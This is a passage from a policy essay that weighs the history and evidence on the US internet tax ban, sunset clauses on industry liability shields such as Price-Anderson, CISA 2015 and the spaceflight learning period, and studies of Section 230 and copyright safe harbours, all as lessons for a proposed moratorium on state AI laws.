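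The stopgap extensions gave the states no such opening. Congress attached the ban to bills it had to pass to keep the government running, and extended it without debating the terms. The House passed a permanent version in 2015. Some senators wanted to pair it with a bill letting states collect sales tax from out-of-state online sellers, which would have given the states something in return. Congress instead put the permanent ban in a trade enforcement bill without the sales tax measure, and the Senate passed that bill by 75 votes to 20 in February 2016. As with the House vote on the AI moratorium, the count mostly reflects support for the larger bill.

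### A wider ban and fewer exempt states

The 1998 definition of internet access left out "telecommunications services". Most people then connected by dialling a number, so the exclusion merely let states keep taxing the phone line. But when phone companies began selling DSL, some states classed it as a telecommunications service and taxed it, while cable broadband, which did the same job, went untaxed. The 2004 renewal extended the ban to DSL.

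It also opened another dispute, over whether states could tax the capacity that internet providers lease from other networks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, sided with the states in *Internet Access Tax Moratorium* (2006). It concluded that the ban covered the sale of access to the final customer but not what a provider bought to make that sale. Telecommunications companies disagreed in writing. Kansas and Ohio had already stopped collecting the tax, and officials in Mississippi and Rhode Island expected their states to follow. The four states' estimated losses totalled a little over $40 million a year.

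In 2007 Congress rewrote the definition as the companies wanted, and it now expressly includes telecommunications that a provider buys to supply access. The Congressional Research Service still described leased fibre as taxable in 2016, but that is hard to reconcile with the new wording. The Multistate Tax Commission (MTC), through which states coordinate tax policy, treats the exemption as clear in its draft *White Paper Section on Internet Tax Freedom Act* (July 2026).

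The 2007 text also covers home pages, email, instant messaging, video clips and "personal electronic storage capacity", even when a company sells them separately from a connection. On this basis, a Louisiana tax appeals board held in 2023 that Apple's iCloud storage, which launched four years after Congress wrote the definition, counts as internet access. But the same text lets states tax paid music, video and voice services that run over the internet.

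Over the same period, the grandfather clause came to protect fewer states. Accounts differ on whether it protected 13 or 10 at the start, and GAO explains both figures. In early 1998, 13 states and the District of Columbia were collecting taxes on internet access, so 13 is the right number for that year. Five of those 14 jurisdictions later repealed their tax or stopped enforcing it. The figure of 10 comes from a 2003 Congressional Budget Office estimate that "as many as 10" states would lose money if the clause ended. By 2014 only Hawaii, New Mexico, North Dakota, Ohio, South Dakota, Texas and Wisconsin were left, and their exemption ended on 30 June 2020.

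### What the states gave up

The usual estimate of the sales tax revenue at stake is $7 billion a year, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *No Justification for Permanently Banning Sales Taxes on Internet Access Charges*. In a longer paper, the Center divided access providers' 2012 receipts of $124.4 billion by 259 million broadband connections to get an average bill of $40.03 a month. It removed 15 per cent of connections to account for tax-exempt customers, such as government offices, and people who would give up the service if it cost more. It then applied each state's ordinary sales tax rates. This gave almost $6.5 billion for the states bound by the ban, and the seven grandfathered states were collecting about $500 million more. The assumed tax is roughly 7.5 per cent, or $3 on the average monthly bill.

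The $7 billion is what states could have raised, and they would probably have raised much less. Mazerov (2014), who had produced the estimate, objected when the National Taxpayers Union presented it as the tax rise consumers would face if the ban lapsed. He wrote that at most a handful of states were likely to tax access, and that none had begun to do so when the ban lapsed for 13 months in 2003 and 2004. That lapse is weaker evidence than it looks, because states could expect Congress to renew the ban, which it did retroactively. Some states had also shown interest in such taxes by taxing DSL. GAO concluded that nobody could say how much revenue the ban had cost overall, partly because Congress passed it when fewer than a fifth of households were online and most states had not yet had reason to consider a tax.

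Estimates of the total vary with the assumptions. The American Action Forum's *Lifting the Ban on Internet Taxes Can Cost Consumers $16.4 Billion* assumed that states would tax internet access at the higher rates they charge on mobile phone service.

The ban took little from states in 1998, but its cost grew with the industry. In 2003 the Congressional Budget Office expected that ending the grandfathered taxes on dial-up and DSL would cost states and localities roughly $160 million to $200 million a year by 2008. By 2016, when Congress made the ban permanent, the seven states still taxing internet access were collecting $563 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the earlier one left out cable broadband, but Texas shows the same pattern. It collected about $50 million in 2004 and a decade later estimated that it would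 lose $358 million under the ban.

### What is still unclear after 28 years

Congress never gave a federal agency the power to interpret the act, so only courts can decide what it means. A state court's ruling may not bind anyone outside that state.

The hardest word in the act is "similar", which it does not define. To identify a discriminatory tax, a court must compare an online sale with a similar offline one. MTC says only that one could argue a music streaming subscription is not similar to a record sold in a shop, because streaming does things a record cannot. A California court ruled in 2025 that streaming is not similar to renting a DVD, even though the films may be the same. A Louisiana board ruled in 2024 that Apple Music is similar to satellite radio. Another federal law forbids states to tax satellite radio, so the ruling extended that exemption to Apple.

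It is also unclear when an email service counts as "incidental" to internet access and how to tell a forbidden tax from a permitted fee. The act has no exception for small or accidental differences in treatment, so in principle a trivial difference could invalidate a whole tax policy.

In 2014 the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities predicted that a permanent ban would lead companies to sue more aggressively. It argued that they had held back because they did not want to give the states an argument at the next renewal. So far the predicted wave of lawsuits has not come. The MTC's list of rulings on discriminatory taxes includes five from before February 2016 and five from after it. The pace is faster but still modest, and governments won four of the later five.

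### Did the ban help the internet spread?

Supporters of the AI moratorium relied on the claim that the ban on internet taxes had benefited the economy. A week before the Senate vote, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, published an estimate of that benefit. CCIA's *Learning from Internet Tax Freedom* (2025) assumes that, without the ban, state taxes would have raised broadband prices by 2.5 per cent. It cites an earlier study's estimate that this would have meant about 5 million fewer connections, a loss of 1.2 per cent of fixed connections and 1.7 per cent of mobile ones. It then applies published estimates of how connectivity affects national income, and calculates that GDP would have been $48 billion lower in 2014. Since about 17 per cent of extra GDP reaches the federal government as tax, CCIA credits the ban with more than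 $8 billion in federal revenue that year.

The estimate of how many connections a price rise would lose is reasonable. It implies that a 1 per cent rise loses 0.5 to 0.7 per cent of customers, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which took the other side of the argument, assumed a loss of 0.5 to 1 per cent.

The step from connections to GDP is much weaker. Dividing $48 billion by 5 million gives $9,600 of lost output a year for each lost connection, while the average connection cost about $480 a year. The customers who would cancel over a price rise of about a dollar a month probably valued the service least, and some would have kept another connection, at home or on a phone. The general relationship between broadband and growth is therefore a poor guide to how much output would fall when they cancelled.

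The 2.5 per cent figure also rests on a political assumption about which states would have taxed access. At ordinary sales tax rates, about a third of the market would have to pay the tax for average prices to rise that much. CCIA calls the figure conservative, but Mazerov's handful of states would not reach it unless they were large. The $7 billion is uncertain for the same reason. The more states would have taxed access, the more the ban cost them and the more it helped users.

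The study behind the 5 million connections was a forecast. The Phoenix Center's *New Study Shows Failure to Renew Internet Tax Freedom Act Will Set* (2014) announced it while Congress was considering renewal. George Ford, the study's author, assumed various tax rates and calculated how many people would drop broadband at each. He wrote in The Hill's *Congressional gridlock threatens to tax the Internet* that a 5 per cent tax would undo four years of growth in fixed connections and that the total loss could reach 30 to 60 million connections. His calculation estimates what a tax would do if people respond to prices as he assumed, but it does not measure what the ban did.

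The grandfather clause left some states outside the ban, so researchers could study whether taxing internet access affected its use. Donald Bruce, John Deskins and William Fox, economists at the University of Tennessee, did this in *Has Internet Access Taxation Affected Internet Use?* (2004), which the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities summarises. They compared ten states that had taxed access at some point with the forty that had not, allowing for differences such as income and education. They found no statistically significant difference in how many households owned a computer, how many had internet access, or how many computer owners had access. The result held up under several statistical methods.

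This is better evidence than the forecasts because it concerns taxes that people actually faced. But it can detect only a fairly large effect, because few states taxed access and their taxes were light. Ohio did not tax residential customers, according to GAO, and Texas exempted the first $25 of each monthly bill, which would have covered many dial-up subscriptions. A comparison that counts such states as taxing ones will tend to find little effect on households, even if a full sales tax would have had a large one. The study also covered all internet access, including dial-up, so it is weaker evidence about broadband.

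The 2004 renewal required GAO to study the ban's effects. GAO's *Telecommunications* (2006), which used a 2005 survey of about 1,500 households, found that taxes made no significant difference to whether companies offered broadband in an area. Households in taxing states were somewhat less likely to subscribe, but the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level, rather than the usual 5 per cent. GAO had no data on prices or tax rates, only on whether a state had a tax, and it warned that the result might reflect other differences between the states.

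Mazerov cited this study as evidence that access taxes did not reduce subscriptions. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, replied in *Misinformation in the Internet Tax Freedom Act Debate* that GAO had not said so. ITIF pointed to the missing price data and the small number of taxing states, and it read a result significant at the 10 per cent level as a finding that taxes do reduce adoption. ITIF was right that a weak result does not prove there was no effect, but it overstated the case when it said the harm would show up in at least 90 of 100 samples. Significance at the 10 per cent level means only that, if taxes had no effect, chance would produce a result this strong less than one time in ten.

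ITIF was also mistaken in saying that GAO had only nine taxing states to work with. About 55 per cent of the households in GAO's data lived in states that it marked as taxing, far more than nine mostly small states could hold. This is probably because GAO asked whether a state or any local government within it taxed access. That may be a worse problem than the one ITIF raised, because many households marked as taxed may have paid no tax, which would make a real effect look smaller than it was.

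ITIF's reply did not address Bruce, Deskins and Fox, but it cited work by the economist Austan Goolsbee, who found that early broadband customers were very sensitive to price, with a 1 per cent rise reducing demand by an average of 2.75 per cent. *The Value of Broadband and the Deadweight Loss of Taxing New Technology* (Goolsbee, 2006) makes the best academic case for the ban. Goolsbee combined data on local demand with data on when companies entered each market, and estimated that a tax in 1998 would have reduced subscriptions. It would also have delayed the arrival of broadband in several places, because a company will not pay the fixed cost of entering a market with too few customers. Counting the delay more than doubled the estimated economic cost of the tax.

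This is also a simulation, and it cannot show whether any state would have imposed the tax. But it suggests why a temporary ban in 1998 could have been worthwhile even if the later comparisons found little effect. The benefit comes from getting networks built sooner, so it fades once they exist. By that reasoning, the case for the ban was strongest in its first few years and much weaker by 2016, when Congress removed the end date.

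The end of the grandfather clause offered a better test than any of these. The last exempt states all had to stop taxing internet access on the same date in mid-2020, so a researcher could compare the change in subscriptions there with the change in other states. CCIA did not attempt this comparison, which the pandemic would have complicated by changing demand for home broadband.

CCIA concluded that pausing state AI rules would "make way for a uniform federal approach". Lessons from a ban on one kind of tax may not apply to a ban on regulation, but even on taxes the act did not lead to a uniform approach. The commission was set up to help design one, but Congress eventually adopted the ban itself instead.

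## When time limits on legal protections end and when they are renewed

Congress first banned internet taxes for three years and later made the ban permanent. A ten-year AI moratorium would also have had an end date, so it matters whether the tax ban's history is typical. Five other American measures help answer that question. Each began as temporary and protected an industry from lawsuits, fees or safety rules. They are well-known cases chosen because they turned out differently, so they can show how a time limit holds or fails, but not how often either happens.

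### How an end date changes the bargaining

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, pointed out that the only formal difference between the two kinds of law is that a temporary law ends unless lawmakers renew it, while a permanent law continues until they repeal it. A bill can fail in committee, fail in either chamber or be vetoed, so whichever side needs a new law has the harder job. Some members of Congress want to give Section 230 an end date so that internet companies would have to win a vote to keep it.

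An industry can often get an expiring liability shield renewed. The shield benefits a fairly small number of companies that know what it is worth to them and already employ lobbyists. The people it will harm mostly do not know that yet, so they cannot organise against renewal, and other critics have to use the end date to challenge the shield.

Gersen doubted that interest groups generally prefer permanent laws. Groups will spend less to win a protection that they expect to lose sooner, so a temporary law is cheaper to obtain and smaller groups can compete for one. His arithmetic also shows how a protection's value depends on its length. Suppose a protection is worth v to a company each year, and the company values each year's benefit at a fraction δ of the previous year's. A permanent protection is then worth v/(1 − δ), and one that lasts n years is worth v(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9,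 a permanent protection is worth 10 times its yearly value, a ten-year one 6.5 times and a three-year one 2.7 times.

Those figures apply only if the protection is certain to end. If the company expects a 90% chance of renewal on the same terms each time, the ten-year protection is worth about 9.5 times its yearly value and the three-year one about 7.9 times. A ten-year protection that everyone expects Congress to renew is therefore worth nearly as much at the start as a permanent one.

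Gersen reached a similar conclusion about lobbying. Opponents of a three-year law have little reason to seek repeal in its second year, because they can save their effort for the renewal. But when the end is ten years away, he argued, "affected interests should act as though temporary legislation is permanent". He also thought, based on anecdotal evidence, that temporary laws are easier to pass. Ted Cruz's office was presumably counting on this when it renamed the AI moratorium a "temporary pause".

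### Do renewal votes force a review?

The argument for time limits on laws is as old as the Constitution, which limits army appropriations to two years. Alexander Hamilton wrote in Federalist 26 that this would oblige Congress to reconsider the need for an army at least that often, and that the opposition would use each occasion to warn the public. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen added that lawmakers are likely to make mistakes when dealing with something new, and that they know more by the second vote. He also argued that lobbyists who need a renewal have a reason not to mislead lawmakers, who can punish them for it. Sofia Ranchordás, another legal scholar, has defended sunset clauses and experimental laws as ways to regulate innovations that lawmakers do not yet understand, with an evaluation before they decide what to do next.

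Congress does not always act on what it learns about temporary laws. It kept extending a tax credit for hiring certain groups of workers despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no influence on hiring. But it refused to extend a tax break for employer-provided legal services, which expired in 1992. In 1986 it renewed Superfund, the programme for cleaning up toxic waste, but rewrote much of the law. Gersen concluded from examples like these that neither automatic renewal nor automatic expiry is the norm, although he had no systematic count.

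Kysar (2011) was more sceptical in *Lasting legislation*. She argued that sunset clauses seldom give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and that they harm the political process. Viswanathan (2007) described one such harm in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code*. Members of Congress put end dates on tax breaks they intend to be permanent to get around budget limits, and the uncertainty lets them extract favours from lobbyists. Lawmakers and lobbyists can then both accept an end date that nobody expects to take effect. Liability shields cost the federal budget little, so the budget motive hardly applies, but the opportunity to extract favours does.

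From 1976, about half the states passed sunset laws, under which government agencies or rules would expire unless legislators reviewed and renewed them. Gersen reported that these laws quickly fell out of favour because the reviews were expensive and seemed to achieve little. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* is more favourable. It associates sunsets on agencies with fairly consistent gains, though their size and durability vary between states, and finds that such laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is not routine. Those conditions are hard to meet when an industry badly wants to keep a protection.

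Gersen also objects that companies may respond to a temporary law differently than to a permanent one, which applies directly to learning periods. They may rush to use a benefit before it ends, or put off costly changes they expect to become unnecessary. An industry that wants its protection renewed also has a reason to behave well until the vote. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities suspected internet companies of doing this when it said they had held back lawsuits against state taxes. If an industry does this, the evidence before Congress at renewal makes the protection look safer than it would be without an end date.

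### Three protections that outlasted their limits

The table gives the history of the five measures up to early December 2026.

| Protection | Original limit | What happened | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption of online services from telephone access charges (1983) | "Temporary", with no date | The regulator proposed ending it in 1987, gave up in 1988 and confirmed it in 1997 | Lost its importance as customers left dial-up |
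| Price-Anderson cap on nuclear accident liability (1957) | Ten years | Long renewals in 1965, 1975, 1988, 2005 and 2024, with some gaps | Runs to the end of 2065 |
| Ban on federal safety rules for people aboard commercial spacecraft (2004) | Eight years | Extended in 2012 and 2015, then several times in 2023 and 2024 | Runs to 1 January 2028 |
| Y2K Act (1999) | Computer failures before 1 January 2003 | Never extended | Covers no later failures |
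| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | Nearly ten years | Lapsed twice; three short renewals | Expires on 11 December 2026 |

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service, created the first of these while deciding how long-distance companies should pay local ones for connecting their calls. Online services also used local lines to reach customers across state borders. The FCC worried that imposing the full charge all at once would raise these services' costs too sharply, so it let them keep paying the flat monthly rates of ordinary business customers. In 1987 it proposed ending the exemption, but online companies and their users campaigned against what they called a "modem tax", and the FCC dropped the idea the following year.

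This exemption was called temporary, but it had no end date and continued unless the FCC acted, which makes it a permanent rule by Gersen's definition. The FCC's commissioners could have ended it without Congress, but they gave up trying. By 1987, customers as well as companies were defending it.

The Price-Anderson Act did have an expiration date. In the 1950s, private insurers would cover no more than $60 million of damage from a reactor accident, and power companies did not want to build reactors while facing unlimited claims. Congress capped total liability for an accident at $560 million and promised that the government would pay up to $500 million of it. It set the act to expire after ten years, hoping that insurers would by then know enough about reactors to cover the risk themselves. Instead, Congress renewed the act five times, for ten, ten, fifteen, twenty and forty years.

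The act is also the best evidence among the five that renewals can improve a law. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's promise with a shared fund. After an accident too large for private insurance, every operator would have to contribute up to $5 million per reactor. Congress raised that to $63 million in 1988, and the amount available for victims is now about $16 billion. These changes moved much of the cost from taxpayers to the industry and made more money available to victims, although Congress kept the cap.

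The fund may explain why opposition to renewal was weaker than one might expect. An aide to the House Interior Committee, quoted by Gersen, said that besides the industry "there are safe energy groups that don't want to see it expire". Critics of nuclear power had a reason to want the act renewed, because without it new reactors would have had no guaranteed source of compensation.

Expiry also threatened the industry less than it appeared to, because it affected only new reactors, while those licensed earlier kept their coverage. The Price-Anderson Act lapsed for about a year from August 1987 and for most of the three years from August 2002, but power companies were not ordering reactors at those times, so little changed. *After the sunset*, an article on temporary laws, makes the broader point that such laws can keep affecting behaviour after they expire. Price-Anderson was designed to have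 this continuing effect, because investors would not finance a reactor with a forty-year life if its protection might end after ten.

The spaceflight ban most resembles the AI moratorium, because it restricts a regulator and its supporters call it a learning period. Since December 2004 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been able to regulate commercial launches to protect people on the ground, but it can write rules to protect those on board only in response to a serious accident or a near miss. Passengers sign a form accepting the risk. Congress assumed that the FAA would learn from the flights, but companies took far longer than expected to begin carrying passengers. When the ban's original eight years ended in 2012, the FAA had almost nothing to learn from, so the first extension was reasonable.

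Later extensions are harder to justify that way. A Virgin Galactic spacecraft crashed fatally on a test flight in October 2014, and a year later Congress extended the ban to October 2023. By then several companies had flown passengers, and researchers at the think tank RAND had reviewed the ban and recommended letting it expire on schedule. Congress instead extended it for a few months at a time and then, in a law renewing the FAA's authority, until 2028. Congress had set the learning period in years rather than flights, so reaching its end did not show whether regulators had learned enough.

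### One that ended on time

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Congress expected many lawsuits over the failures and passed the Y2K Act in July 1999. Before suing, a victim had to notify the company responsible and, if it offered to fix the problem, give it time to do so. The act also limited punitive damages against small businesses and usually made each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. It did not apply to personal injury claims, and it covered only failures before 1 January 2003.

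The Y2K problem caused few serious failures, and by 2003 software companies had no reason to ask for an extension of their legal protections. Gersen noted that legislators sometimes pass a temporary law because they believe the problem is temporary. That belief is often wrong. He gave two other examples. New Deal farm policy was meant for short-term market conditions, but Congress followed it with permanent farm legislation. In 2002 Congress passed a three-year federal backstop for terrorism insurance, and it has kept renewing it even though, as Gersen observed, the reinsurance market had already largely recovered when the backstop became law. The Y2K problem was tied to a fixed date, so its end did not depend on anyone's judgement about the market.

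### One that nobody will renew for long

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share information about cyber threats with the government or each other. It expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November until 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires*, 2025). It lapsed again for a few days before a spending law of 3 February extended it to 30 September 2026. The renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). Another stopgap funding bill then extended it to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

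The theory of organised beneficiaries predicts that the information sharing law will be renewed easily. The White House wants a long extension, a House committee voted unanimously for one lasting until 2035, and Democrats and Republicans in the Senate have sponsored bills that would do the same. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked Congress for ten more years on 1 November 2026. The groups argued that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders must share warnings faster.

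Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he would support one if Congress also barred the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, so his objection is not to the act's liability shield. He is angry about the past conduct of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares the act's initials, and Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the two. Because the act expires unless Congress renews it, Paul can demand something unrelated in exchange for allowing a vote, whereas if the act were permanent he would have had to hold up another bill.

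The short renewals have not produced the review that defenders of sunsets hope for. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* noted that the February extension changed only the date in the statute. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share such information, told Roll Call that the law's definitions would benefit from an update to cover AI, including distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. He had not seen much change in how companies share information, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) likewise said that companies could hardly plan around a law with so many short renewals and lapses.

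The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the information-sharing act for ten years, but the Senate version has no such extension. Government funding also runs out on 11 December, and Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that the most likely outcome was another stopgap, probably into February or March. Earlier stopgaps also renewed the act, so a fourth short renewal is more likely than a long one or a permanent end.

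### What separates the outcomes

Of the five protections, only the Y2K Act has really ended, and the companies it protected no longer needed it. Software companies in 1999 were as well organised as power companies, so a concentrated beneficiary cannot explain why the other protections lasted. Organisation decides the outcome when an industry still wants its protection, and the industries covered by the other four did, because the risk, or the cost of bearing it, had no natural end.

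Organised groups can also benefit when a law that burdens them expires. In 1994, Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years. Gersen attributes Congress's failure to extend the ban in 2004 to lobbying by the National Rifle Association and to election-year politics. The gun lobby only had to prevent a vote, while the nuclear industry had to win one, and both succeeded. These are only two cases, but they suggest that an end date limits a shield less than it limits a rule that restricts an industry, because a group strong enough to stop a renewal is often strong enough to obtain one.

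Must-pass bills help a protection survive, but they do not determine for how long. Congress extended Price-Anderson by forty years in an annual spending law in March 2024, but it has extended the information-sharing act by only months at a time in similar laws. Those extensions have been short because of Paul, whose committee controls the subject. The internet tax ban was in much the same position in 2014 and 2015.

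An AI moratorium would have no date like 1 January 2000 to mark the end of the problem, and the companies it protected would probably be larger by the time it expired. But they would face opponents who are already organised. State governments can see what they lose under a ban without waiting for an accident, and they won concessions when Congress renewed the internet tax ban in 2004 and 2007.

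## Whether the shields helped internet firms grow, and which firms gained

Supporters of the internet shields and of the AI moratorium claimed that temporary protection lets young companies grow and gives lawmakers time to learn. Economists have tested the growth claim several times, often with funding from companies that wanted to keep the protection.

### The argument for waiting

The Clinton administration set out the argument officially in July 1997, in *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. It wanted the private sector to lead and governments to avoid undue restrictions on online business. Where governments had to act, it wanted predictable, minimal, consistent and simple rules. Congress passed the tax ban and the copyright safe harbour the following year.

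The argument for waiting is that a legislature regulating a new technology has to guess how people will use it, and can guess badly even when it means to help. Congress, for instance, had to revise its 1998 definition of internet access after only six years. A bad guess in a prohibition does more damage because the products it prevents never appear, so nobody campaigns for them, whereas people who suffer a visible harm can ask for a law against it. Lawmakers who wait will still make mistakes, but they will be able to see them.

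Thierer, in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, warned that AI companies faced the "Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks", which would hurt new businesses and competition. He expected general state law to keep covering AI during a moratorium, so officials could learn from real cases, and legislators would need special rules only where the general ones failed. CCIA, the technology trade group, argued that the internet tax ban had given a new technology "breathing room" to mature and that AI needed the same. It predicted that companies facing different rules in California, Texas, New York and Florida would delay or cancel features that did not work under all of them.

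The other part of the argument is that lawsuits threaten small companies most. Chander (2014), in *How Law Made Silicon Valley*, asked readers to imagine a venture capital firm in about 2005 deciding whether to fund a start-up. The start-up is less than a year old and has millions of users, who share text, photos and videos, but it is losing money and needs a large investment to survive. If a court could make the start-up pay for what its users post, the investors could lose their hundred million dollars to damages and lawyers' fees. Chander argued that American law in the 1990s removed this fear.

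Investors had some reason to worry about liability. Record companies sued the backers of Napster, a music-sharing service, arguing that the backers effectively controlled the company. The backers settled in 2006 and 2007 for an estimated nine-figure sum, according to *Lost in the Clouds* (Lerner and Rafert, 2015).

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem with waiting in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, changing it is easy, but nobody knows its effects well enough to say what to change. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. A British royal commission in the 1900s thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

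Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that would be easy to correct if they turned out to be wrong. He did not conclude that they should regulate early. His advice applies to shields as much as to restrictions, since a shield is also an early rule that lawmakers write in ignorance. Congress wrote Section 230 with bulletin boards like Prodigy's in mind, and courts now apply it to the software that chooses which posts Facebook users see.

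Waiting to regulate helps only if knowledge grows faster than the difficulty of changing course. Time alone does not produce knowledge, as the first eight years of the ban on regulating commercial spaceflight showed.

Section 230 limits what lawmakers can learn by keeping most of the lawsuits it covers from reaching discovery. The AI moratorium, as its supporters read it, would have blocked discovery less often, but it would have stopped states from trying different AI rules and seeing which ones work.

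### Why Section 230 has no control group

To measure a law's effect, researchers need people or places it did not affect. The internet tax ban left a few such places, but Section 230 left none, because it took effect in every state on the same day and no state can opt out. The federal appeals courts then read it in broadly the same way, so researchers cannot compare strict regions with lenient ones. They learn little by comparing the years before and after 1996, because the commercial web was only a few years old and almost everything about it was changing.

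Lerner and Rafert describe a similar problem in intellectual property law, where legislatures often change the rules alongside other reforms or in response to economic shifts. Copyright researchers can at least study court rulings and takedown notices. *Empirical Approaches to Intermediary Liability* (Erickson and Kretschmer, 2019) draws on a catalogue of copyright research to assess two decades of safe harbours.

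Chander compared the United States with Europe and Asia, where internet companies faced stricter rules. He argued that American judges and legislators deliberately lowered these companies' legal risks through Section 230, generous copyright rules and weak privacy law, which together amounted to a "cobbled industrial policy". He reported that Google and Yahoo kept their search servers outside Japan because they feared that Japanese copyright law made search engines illegal. He likened the American approach to that of nineteenth-century judges who, according to the historian Morton Horwitz, changed liability rules to favour industry at the expense of the poor. Chander accepted that the internet's legal privileges also had drawbacks.

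The Japanese example is good evidence that a law can drive a business abroad, but weaker evidence about why American companies came to lead the world, because the United States had many other advantages. Chander acknowledged several, including Stanford and Berkeley, abundant venture capital, and California's ban on contracts that stop employees from joining a rival. He also compared three bodies of law at once, so he could not tell how much Section 230 contributed. China fits his theory poorly, because WeChat and Alibaba became giants in a country that holds platforms responsible for what users post, though the Chinese government also kept out many of their American rivals. Google supported Chander's research with grants, which he disclosed.

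### What one lawsuit costs

Legal costs are the most direct evidence that a shield matters to small companies. Engine, a non-profit that lobbies for start-ups, asked in-house and outside lawyers what it costs to defend a claim over something a user posted. Its *Primer* gives their answers for each stage of a case, and Engine confirmed the figures in 2021.

| Stage | Cost to the company |
|---|---|
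| Answering a threatening letter | Up to $3,000 or more |
| Asking the judge to dismiss the claim at the outset | Usually $15,000 to $40,000, sometimes $80,000 |
| Asking for an early ruling on a few undisputed facts, such as who wrote the post | $15,000 to more than $150,000 |
| Going through discovery and towards a trial | $100,000 to more than $500,000 |

By these figures, a start-up that relies on Section 230 may pay $15,000 to $80,000 to end a case that could otherwise cost it several hundred thousand dollars. Each side in a US lawsuit usually pays its own lawyers, so a company that wins does not usually recover its legal costs. Without early dismissal, a start-up would have good reason to settle even a claim it expected to defeat.

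Engine did not report how many lawyers it interviewed, and most of them could only guess at the cost of the last stage. The figures also cover only companies that have been sued. The shield's value to a typical start-up depends on how often such suits would be filed without it, which nobody knows. Even with the shield, a plaintiff can usually revise a failed complaint to allege that the company wrote the post itself, and the company then pays for another round of litigation.

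Tummarello (2024), Engine's executive director, told a House subcommittee that ending Section 230 in a little over 18 months, with no agreed replacement, would expose start-ups to "ruinous litigation". The cost figures support her claim about repeal without a replacement. They are less useful for judging a narrower shield, whose effect on legal bills would depend on whether judges could still dismiss weak claims early.

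### A copyright ruling and venture capital

The best study of whether legal risk affects investment concerns a court decision, not one of the shields. In 2006 the cable company Cablevision announced a video recorder that would keep customers' recordings on Cablevision's servers instead of in a box at home. Television companies and other copyright owners sued and won before a trial judge in March 2007, but in August 2008 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, ruled for Cablevision. Lawyers expected the decision to help any company that stored files for its customers.

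CCIA commissioned Josh Lerner, a Harvard Business School professor, to study whether venture capitalists invested more after the ruling. IP-Watch's *Less Copyright Liability Seen Boosting Cloud Computing Investment* (2011) noted that the trade group's members included Google and Microsoft. Lerner published a fuller version with Greg Rafert in 2015, funded by CCIA, Harvard Business School and a research network in Toulouse.

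Lerner and Rafert used a database of investments in 243 cloud computing companies. For each quarter from 2006 to 2010, they calculated these companies' share of all venture investment in information technology, separately for the United States and the European Union. The American ruling had no force in Europe, so Europe served as the control group. The share rose in both places, but by 2.57 percentage points more in the United States. Depending on the method, this implied between $728 million and about $1.3 billion of extra American investment over two and a half years.

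Several checks suggest that the ruling caused the rise in investment. Investment rose significantly in companies that rent out storage, which the ruling affected most, but not in companies that supply ready-made software, which seldom hold customers' copyrighted files. It rose more in the three states where the ruling was binding. Venture investment in internet companies as a whole did not rise relative to Europe. Shares in 25 listed companies with cloud businesses also gained 1.2 to 1.4 per cent over two days beyond what the wider market would explain.

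The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Investment in American cloud companies averaged $131 million a quarter in the ten quarters before the ruling and $184.7 million in the ten quarters from then on. The total rise, about $540 million, is less than even the lowest estimate of the ruling's effect. That estimate can be right only if investment would otherwise have fallen, which is plausible, since the financial crisis struck weeks after the decision. But the estimate of how far it would have fallen depends on investment in European companies, which was only $7 million to $9 million a quarter, so a few deals could change the result.

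Lerner and Rafert also reported that cloud investment declined in France and Germany, relative to the rest of the European Union, after courts there ruled against similar recording services. The relative decline occurred because investment rose faster elsewhere in Europe. French cloud companies received no venture money in the three years before the French ruling and about $450,000 a quarter in the two years after it. German cloud companies received none in the two and a half years before the 2006 ruling or the two and a half years after it.

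The paper acknowledges that it did not measure whether society gained, since the rulings may also have affected established companies' investment and the making of new creative works. The legal certainty also did not last. Aereo, which streamed television over the internet, set up in New York to take advantage of the Cablevision ruling, but in 2014 the Supreme Court decided that its service infringed copyright.

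### Two estimates from industry consultants

Google commissioned Oxera's *The economic impact of safe harbours on Internet intermediary start-ups* (2015) and, with the consultancy, chose Chile, Germany, India and Thailand as the countries to study. Oxera interviewed 20 people, including entrepreneurs, investors and lawyers. It then made assumptions about how start-ups in each country gain users, raise money and spend it, and simulated the effect of making liability law clearer and cheaper to follow. In the simulation, the success rate of start-ups rose by 4 per cent in Chile and 24 per cent in Thailand, where individuals can go to prison for breaking the rules. The expected profits of successful start-ups rose by 1 to 5 per cent.

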